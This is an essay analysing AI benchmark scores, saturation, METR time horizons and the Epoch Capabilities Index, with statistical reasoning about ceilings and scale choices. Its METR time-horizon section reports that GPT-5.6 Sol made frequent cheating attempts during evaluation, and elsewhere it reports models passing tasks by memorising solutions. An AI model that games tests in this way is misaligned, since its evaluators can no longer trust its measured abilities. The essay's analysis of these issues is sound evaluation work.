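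The audited tasks were the hardest ones, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 are impossible, the ceiling is 83.6%, and the best model had less than three points left to gain. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is then 1.25 in log-odds, compared with 0.35 if the ceiling is 100%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, which would make the same rise 0.43 to 0.58.

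But models can exceed the ceiling by solving "impossible" tasks from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or official solutions. Counting those 31 tasks as solvable would raise the ceiling to about 90% for a model that has memorized them. Near the ceiling, faulty tests can therefore hide real progress and memorized answers can inflate scores, and readers can't separate these effects using the score alone.

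OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best score on that test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks too, and reports the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

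If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 66–73%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks worth at least 8 to 14 points. Lax tests, which accept an incomplete fix, explain some of this. They were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it must have earned another four or five points on tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or remembering the solution. The share of broken tasks is therefore only a rough guide to the highest possible score. The 57-point rise is too large for these faults to explain, but they make the next few points of improvement very hard to interpret.

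### FrontierMath Tier 4: one problem at a time

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, two of them public. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, normally scores models only on the private ones. The Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), gives the best score at launch as about 5%. Later records rose as follows:

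| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 |
| October 2025 | 13% | −1.9 |
| March 2026 | 38% | −0.5 |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The early scores rest on very few answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% by solving six of 48 problems. It also solved six in a second run, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 problems. The model solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back, but even that 30-point difference wasn't statistically significant. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

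The last record comes from a different set of problems. Epoch AI first put the error rate for the whole benchmark at 7–10%, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in June was 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 deleted, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and deleted 7, which left 43, of which 41 are private.

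Some of the rise from 48% to 97.6% must come from this repair. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly unchanged. If no model could get credit for the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems before the repair, the highest possible score was about 62%, and May's record of 48% was already about 77% of that.

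The pace of progress more than tripled after May without this adjustment, from 0.29 to 0.94 log-odds a month, but rose only from 0.37 to 0.61 with it. The adjustment assumes that a model could never have earned the mark on a flawed problem, which is probably too strong, so the true figures may lie in between. Comparing one model's scores on the old and new Tier 4 sets would measure the effect better.

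The later pace also depends heavily on one problem. With 41 problems, each is worth 2.4 points, and a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. If GPT-6 Astra, which set that record, had solved 39, the adjusted pace after May would have been 0.43 log-odds a month, only slightly above the earlier pace. If it had solved all 41, its log-odds would have been infinite. Models went from solving almost none of these problems to almost all of them in about fourteen months, but it is much less certain that they sped up towards the end. QbitAI reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

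The errors probably distorted an earlier forecast as well. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of various models on the easier tiers. GPT-5 solved only 46% of the problems even with 32 attempts at each, and those attempts added just one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI later corrected or deleted 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so errors in the answer key probably explain part of the apparent limit on what the models could do.

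### How many benchmarks have reached this point

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if two conditions hold: the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically, and they are near the highest score anyone can achieve. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may start the scores moving again. The study covers 60 text-based benchmarks, which the team drew mainly from developers' own reports. It compares the best score with the fifth-best:

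R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. It was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the team calls high or very high saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. In an analysis that considered several factors together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

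The headline figure depends on how the team measures noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, the team replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a 500-question test is treated as if it had about 22. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, classed as "very high". With the usual standard error for 500 questions, the index would be 0.14, or "low". When the team made this change for all 60 benchmarks, their order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same class out of five. Zhu found the same pattern in estimates of AI prices, with stable rankings but changing amounts.

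The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%. The leading scores can stay close together even during fast progress, if five companies improve at the same pace.

Differences between models can persist after their scores have converged. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a 2026 study of transcripts, recreated saturation by taking older questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. It then predicted newer models' ability on harder questions using only their correct answers. In the most successful method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. This method cut the squared error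 by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

The method was least helpful for the first reasoning models in the study, where it would have mattered most. Those models came out in early 2025 and solved problems in a new way. Judge models from late 2024 underestimated them because they had been calibrated on earlier models.

### The chart with ever-steeper lines

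A well-known chart appears to show AI catching up with people faster and faster. Kiela and colleagues published it in *Dynabench* (2021), and the statistics site Our World in Data later produced an extended version. Each line follows the best score on one benchmark, rescaled so that the first score is −100 and human performance is 0:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

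The line for MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, takes nearly two decades to reach zero, while the line for GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, takes about a year. Many readers see the steeper lines as a sign that progress is accelerating.

Steady progress can produce the same picture. Suppose AI starts 20 units below human ability and gains one unit a year, and researchers introduce new tests along the way:

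| Test introduced | Distance to human ability | Years to reach it | Slope on the chart (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Year 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Year 18 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

The last line is ten times as steep as the first, although the pace never changes. Every line covers the same 100 points on the chart, so a test that starts close to human performance gets a steep line. In this example, all the lines reach zero in the same year. On the real chart they cross zero at different times because the tests cover different skills, but a smaller starting gap still makes a line steeper.

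The choice of tests adds to the effect. A chart from 2021 can't show a test from 2018 taking more than three years to reach human level, whereas older tests have had time to show slow progress. Chart makers also have less reason to include a recent test on which progress is slow, because its line is short and unfinished.

The choice of human baseline also affects how advanced AI appears. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020, they measured 34.5% for ordinary online workers and estimated 89.8% for experts. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, so AI had already passed the workers when the test appeared, but even GPT-4 was still slightly below the expert estimate in 2023. Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of their definition of saturation partly because researchers measure them inconsistently.

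None of this rules out a real acceleration. The chart shows that new tests stay useful for less time than older ones did. To find out whether AI progress has sped up, researchers have to place the tests on a common scale of difficulty, as the Epoch Capabilities Index attempts to do.

### Two claims of a plateau

In April 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, responded to a claim by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, that AI capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In his post, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus argued that progress was slowing. According to a summary of the post, he relied on MMLU and the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. He saw huge gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a modest one from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

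One reader commented that a score of 85% can't double. Another suggested using the odds, p / (1 − p), and calculated them for three scores from the post: about 1.2 for 54%, 5.7 for 85% and 6.7 for 87%. By this measure, 93% would be about twice as good as 87%. Using odds corrects the scale but doesn't remove the slowdown. In log-odds, the gain from 85% to 87% is only about a ninth of the gain from 54% to 85%, or about a seventh with a ceiling of 93.5%.

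Marcus' choice of models is a weaker part of his case. Another reader noted that OpenAI seemed to have meant GPT-4 Turbo as a faster version of GPT-4, so a small improvement was no surprise. GPT-4 Turbo also came only eight months after GPT-4, which came nearly three years after GPT-3. If the three scores belong to these models, the monthly pace in log-odds fell to a little under half, a much smaller drop than a fall to a ninth.

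Later results went against Marcus's forecast. Within a year, OpenAI's reasoning models had gained more than 1,900 rating points on Codeforces, and o3 had passed 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Scores did pause in 2023 and early 2024, as Marcus described. But one of his two tests was MMLU, on which GPT-4 was already within about seven points of the probable ceiling, leaving almost no room for later gains to show.

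*Large language models are not improving exponentially* (March 2026) makes a more careful argument, again disputing Mollick, who had fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks. All four have a maximum score of 100%, but exponential curves have no upper limit. Mollick's curve for GDPval, which compares AI's work on professional tasks with that of human experts, would have passed 100% in late April. The essay argues that S-shaped logistic curves suit the data better, and concludes that progress is slowing.

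Smaller gains in percentage points near a benchmark's ceiling don't necessarily mean that progress is slowing. When a score follows a logistic curve over time, its odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) grow exponentially, even while the point gains shrink. On GDPval, the latest gain, from about 71% to 83%, was the smallest so far in points, but the odds doubled from 2.4 to 4.9 in about three months.

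Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, supports the essay better. No model on Mollick's chart had reached 40%, so the ceiling can't explain a slowdown there. According to the essay, a straight line fits about as well as the exponential. In this range, equal gains in points mean shrinking gains in log-odds, so a straight line would be a slowdown in log-odds. But the chart has only nine models, which is too few to show which curve is right.

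## METR's time horizon: the same data on linear and logarithmic axes

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it should avoid the problems that other benchmarks have near 100%. It expresses a model's ability as a task length, based on how long skilled people need for each of METR's tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

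To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons are about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, so β is about 0.6. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks.

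The curve uses the logarithm of task time, so the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks counts the same as the step from one-minute to two-minute tasks. But the horizon is in ordinary minutes, and people plot it on both linear and logarithmic axes.

### Exponential growth looks steepest at the end

METR originally estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A horizon that starts at one minute and grows at that rate reaches 32 minutes after five doublings. On a linear chart that ends there, the line climbs the upper half of the chart in the last seven months. If the chart continues for five more doublings, to 1,024 minutes, the 32-minute point sits at about 3% of the height, in what looks like a long flat stretch. The line seems to turn vertical shortly before the last date on the chart, wherever the chart ends.

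Each doubling adds more than all the growth before it. Going from 512 to 1,024 minutes adds 512 minutes, one more than all the growth from 1 to 512. On a logarithmic axis, the line bends only when the percentage growth rate changes, so growth by a constant number of minutes looks like a slowdown.

Four models from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, show how much this matters:

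| Model | Release date (2025) | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval | Minutes gained per day | Doublings per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 | 32–106 | | |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 | 74–201 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 | 117–480 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 | 170–729 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The time horizon grew by about a minute a day, which appears as roughly steady progress on a linear axis but as a slowdown to about a quarter of the initial pace on a logarithmic axis.

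The intervals are too wide to decide between these descriptions. If the horizon had doubled at a constant rate from 60 to 320 minutes, it would have been 82 minutes in April and 164 in August. If it had gained the same number of minutes every day, it would have been 109 and 216. Both pairs fall within METR's intervals. The models attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest. But in a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warned against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The note's author had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

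The data support claims about several years better than claims about a few months, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* also argues. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which interprets the January release, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, up from roughly 3 times, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The 89-day figure is compatible with a slowdown during 2025 because it also covers 2024, when growth was faster. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only 5 or 6 minutes.

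The estimated pace also depends on the mix of tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. In January METR expanded the set to 228 tasks. This lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models were the same.

### How large was the jump to Opus 4.6?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Its horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) isn't directly comparable with the figures in the January table, because METR corrected its method in March. A term in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares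 the 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 with 293 for Opus 4.5, instead of the 320 in the January table.

The rise from 293 to 719 minutes is a gain of about 5.8 minutes a day on the linear axis, six times the previous pace. On the logarithmic axis, it is 1.8 doublings per 100 days, more than three times the previous pace. The jump therefore appears on both axes, but other analyses of the same results make it much smaller.

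About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's to 7 hours 11 minutes. The rise from Opus 4.5 is then about 0.8 doublings per 100 days, close to the pace earlier in 2025. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The improvement on those tasks is probably real, but a measure of general progress shouldn't depend so heavily on a few tasks.

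METR also tried giving all models the same β. This version best predicted results on held-out tasks, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique from October, uses the same approach to reproduce METR's chart.

The apparent pace also depends on the success rate chosen. According to Lewis's figures, the 50% horizon rose by 1.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by only half a doubling, or about 40%. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that on the 80% chart, Opus 4.6 lies on a straight line with o3 and GPT-5.2. The two horizons had previously risen together, so one reader's friend took the difference as evidence that noise had inflated the 50% value.

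METR found a likely reason. It changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, which could only improve its results. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. There are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end. A model can therefore get a longer 50% horizon by failing more easy tasks.

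Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon should mean. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks chosen at random, because the hardest tasks pull down the success rate. METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that their curve already allows for part of this variation because they fit it to all the tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that rough estimates of how long the tasks take people had distorted the reanalysis.

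This dispute matters more for the level of the line than for its slope. If every horizon is ten times too long, correcting the error moves the line down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. At the 4.3-month doubling time in the reanalysis, that correction delays the projected date of any milestone by about 14 months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results, explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

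### Is an hour a natural unit?

Lizka Vaintrob, who has written about AI benchmark scales, sees various limitations in METR's work but counts time horizons among the few measures with fairly natural units. Most benchmarks combine assorted questions, and the choice of questions stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. A time horizon instead estimates a quantity that exists outside the test. Hours have a true zero and are all the same length, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning.

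Lewis replies that equal amounts of task time needn't represent equal amounts of ability. He points out that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks completed, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. On a set of 228 equally weighted tasks, that is about 14 tasks. The relationship is close because every model attempts the whole set, so the number of successes nearly determines the fitted ability, ln h. If models solve 14 more tasks every few months, their progress looks steady on a chart of percentages and exponential on a chart of hours.

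*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The original set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, so a few of them could move the horizon a lot. A commenter replies that the straight line comes from measuring task length on a logarithmic scale, and that the logistic shape contributes little. The commenter adds that the trend spans six years and that other datasets show a similar one. Lewis accepts that the relationship between score and horizon is a real finding, because METR measured human times separately from the models' results.

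His explanation is that human completion times grow exponentially with difficulty. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs. If a model climbs one step every seven months, the difficulty of the tasks it can complete rises steadily, but their length in hours grows exponentially. Research on human test-takers supports this. Their completion times tend to follow a bell curve only on a logarithmic scale, and differences in ability multiply the time instead of adding to it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on tasks from its own code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group. With a different group, all the horizons might double or halve, but their growth rate would stay about the same.

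Lewis also points out that treating hours as units of ability has an odd consequence. Opus 4.5's horizon is 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer, so one upgrade would be a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI. He admits that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. But any quantity that keeps doubling will give such results, and the record contains others. On a linear reading, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than everything before Opus 4.1, and o3 lies roughly halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4.

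This argument relies on fallible intuitions about how much better the newer models are. Hours may also be the right unit for economic value, even if they are a poor unit for ability, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But Lewis doubts that the horizon is a good guide to economic value. It rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while the effect of AI on productivity in METR's studies of software developers went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Hours are useful for deciding how large a job to give a model, but anyone who says that AI is improving faster than before needs a reason for choosing hours over their logarithm.

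Epoch AI's composite index of benchmark scores gives some support to the logarithm. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a relationship between the index and the horizon, and kept the rest to test it:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is the latent ability estimated from ordinary benchmarks. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). For GPT-4 and GPT-5, with abilities of 1.60 and 2.65, the formula gives horizons of 3.8 and 181 minutes. METR's estimates at the time were 5.4 and 138 minutes. Each unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40, so when ability grows steadily by 0.55 units a year, the horizon multiplies by about 7.6 each year, or doubles roughly every four months.

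The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index and an upward curve in hours. The fit shows that two groups using mostly different tests found nearly linear progress on similar scales. It doesn't prove that the index is spaced correctly, because that spacing depends on the assumed logistic curve.

### The bend in 2024

A logarithmic axis turns an exponential into a straight line, but METR's line still bends upward around 2024. Lewis suggests that the bend could come from where one group of tasks ends and another begins. The current task set has 66 tasks from a group called SWAA, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains that SWAA tasks are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while HCAST tasks take from about a minute to 30 hours.

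A long task succeeds only if many small steps go right, so slightly more reliable steps can raise the success rate a lot, as with the ten-token answers under exact-match marking. A model that improves at a constant pace would seem to progress slowly while it works through the SWAA tasks and faster once it reaches HCAST. Lewis finds that the models' overall scores began to rise faster at about 25%, near the point where the SWAA tasks run out.

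Some of METR's results fit this idea. The fitted curve overestimates models' success on short tasks, and a trend based on HCAST alone is steeper than the one for the full set. But in March 2023 GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, longer than any SWAA task, so the timing fits only loosely. Reasoning models also appeared in 2024 and could have caused a real acceleration. Lewis presents the seam as a possible explanation and suspects a similar problem in Epoch AI's index.

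*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of another benchmark, finds that a single curve without a bend fits that benchmark's horizons well from June 2023 to February 2026. Lewis would expect this from a benchmark without a seam. The evidence is weak, however, because the record begins only shortly before 2024 and the horizons are not based on measured human times.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, looked at METR's tasks by length. The table gives the yearly change in success rate, in percentage points, before and after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024:

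| Time a person needs | Before | After | After, as predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

A statistical model in which a single ability rises and every task keeps its difficulty predicts nearly the same pattern as the data, where progress seems to have stopped on short tasks and sped up on long ones. Success on short tasks was already near 100%, so it had little room to rise, while success on long tasks had been near zero. Only the tasks over four hours improved clearly more than predicted. METR usually ran newer AI models with newer supporting software, so even that difference may not come from the AI models themselves.

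To avoid this problem, Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that doesn't use such software. There the newer models gained an extra 0.40 log-odds on the hardest problems, equivalent to raising their success rate from about 18% to 25%. This suggests a small additional gain on hard problems, but it doesn't settle whether ability itself sped up in 2024, because the single-ability model is compatible with ability rising at any pace.

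### Too few long tasks

The horizon has no maximum, but the task set limits how much METR can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. It relies on estimates for the others, and calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. METR has probably overestimated many of the tasks listed as longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

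METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far apart estimates can be in that range. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it detected more cheating attempts than for any public model it had evaluated with the same software. R&D World reports three estimates of its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
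| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest value is close to the result for Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The two are more than four doublings apart, or over a year of progress even at a doubling time of 89 days. On a linear axis, the lowest would look like almost no change and the highest like a vertical line. The highest value is about nine times the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the fitted curve far beyond the data. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

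### Other curves through the same points

A straight line on a logarithmic axis isn't the only shape that fits METR's results. The *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysis tried four, and all of them fitted the data about equally well. Their forecasts for when a model will reach a 50% horizon of one month, or of 125 years, differ widely:

| Shape of the trend on a logarithmic axis | One month | 125 years |
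|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, bending upward | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates are averages, and the 95% interval for the straight line's 125-year date runs from June 2031 to October 2033. A METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out pre-2023 models, and guessed that the earlier record would favour a straight line or a slight upward bend. After adding those models, the author still found that the shapes fitted about equally well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but the data gave almost no information about that date.

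*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues for a plateau. It models METR's data as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning. In this fit, growth in the underlying models began to slow just after September 2024, and reasoning gains would soon start to slow too. The S-shape had the lowest error of the three shapes the paper compared.

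METR replies on its results page that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Small changes in the data can therefore produce completely different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular date for a plateau, but it also makes the lack of a slowdown so far weak evidence against one later. Another weakness of the two-curve forecast is that it leaves no room for a third source of improvement after reasoning. In METR's own comparison, from March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve.

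### When the horizontal axis is logarithmic

OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest. One plotted accuracy against the computation used in training, and the other against the computation used to answer. Accuracy seemed to rise steadily in both, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that many readers thought these charts were better news than they were.

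When only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means diminishing returns instead of exponential growth. Suppose a model scores 20% with $1 of computation per question and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in spending. It scores 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. These scores form a straight line on such a chart, but the last 20 points cost an extra $900 per question, nine times the $100 needed to reach 60%. On an ordinary dollar axis, the curve would rise steeply at first and then flatten.

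METR's chart plots time horizon against date, so it doesn't show how much each success costs. In the essays introduced by *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that the cost of long tasks may be growing even faster than their length. He also attributes most recent gains in reasoning to using much more computation each time a model is run. If he is right, part of the growth in time horizons comes from larger budgets, and that growth could slow when developers can't keep increasing those budgets.

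Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that longer tasks naturally cost more, whether a person or an AI does them. If a task ten times as long needs ten times as much computation, the cost of AI relative to a person stays the same. If it needs thirty times as much, the cost of AI per hour of human work triples. Only the second case supports Ord's concern. Redwood Research suspects that in 2025 models mostly got better at a given cost relative to human labour, though extra computation probably mattered more for some results, such as the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Plotting success rate against cost as a share of a person's wages, separately for each task length, would help show which explanation fits.

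## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the reported acceleration of 2024

Like METR's trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index bends upward around 2024. The index combines scores from many benchmarks and, unlike them, has no maximum score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The pace of AI progress therefore nearly doubled if a point represents the same amount of progress in 2022 as in 2025, which depends on how the index converts benchmark scores into points.

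### From 1,324 scores to one scale

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks, but about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. To fill the gaps, they assumed that each benchmark follows a logistic curve with its own difficulty and discrimination (steepness).

A computer program starts with a discrimination of 1 for every benchmark and sets all abilities and difficulties to 0. It then adjusts these values to make the squared errors between predicted and real scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The program doesn't use release dates, so if ability rises in a straight line over time, that trend isn't built into the formula.

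The zero point and unit of this scale are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65 when the easy benchmark WinoGrande was the anchor. The published index rescales these values to 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points. Rescaling doesn't affect which of two gaps is larger, but a model with 150 points isn't 50% more able than one with 100.

The distances between models come from the link function. In an example from Gregory Lewis' *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one model scores 27% and another scores 88% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1. On the logistic curve, the first model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the second is two units above it, so they are three units apart. A rise from 88% to 95% on the same curve is 0.95 units, almost as much as a rise from 27% to 50%.

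A model that has taken two benchmarks joins them together. Suppose three successive models take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3, both with a discrimination of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27% | 1.8% | −1 |
| Second | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Third | 99.3% | 88% | 5 |

Progress seems to slow down on the easy benchmark and speed up on the hard one, even though each model is three units better than the last.

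This result depends heavily on the hard benchmark's discrimination. If it were 2 instead of 1, the rise from 27% to 88% would equal only 1.5 units, and progress would have halved. The scores that could rule this out are close to 0% or 100%. With a discrimination of 2, the third model would be expected to score 97.1% on the easy benchmark instead of 99.3%, and the first model 0.1% on the hard one instead of 1.8%. A few errors in the answer key could easily hide such differences.

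The real fit uses far more models, but it also has to estimate 253 values from 1,324 scores, or about one value for every five scores. Its predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points, partly because a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability would suggest, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

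### A break in April 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that had set a record, which left 17. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for it. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave a range for each result:

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
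| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

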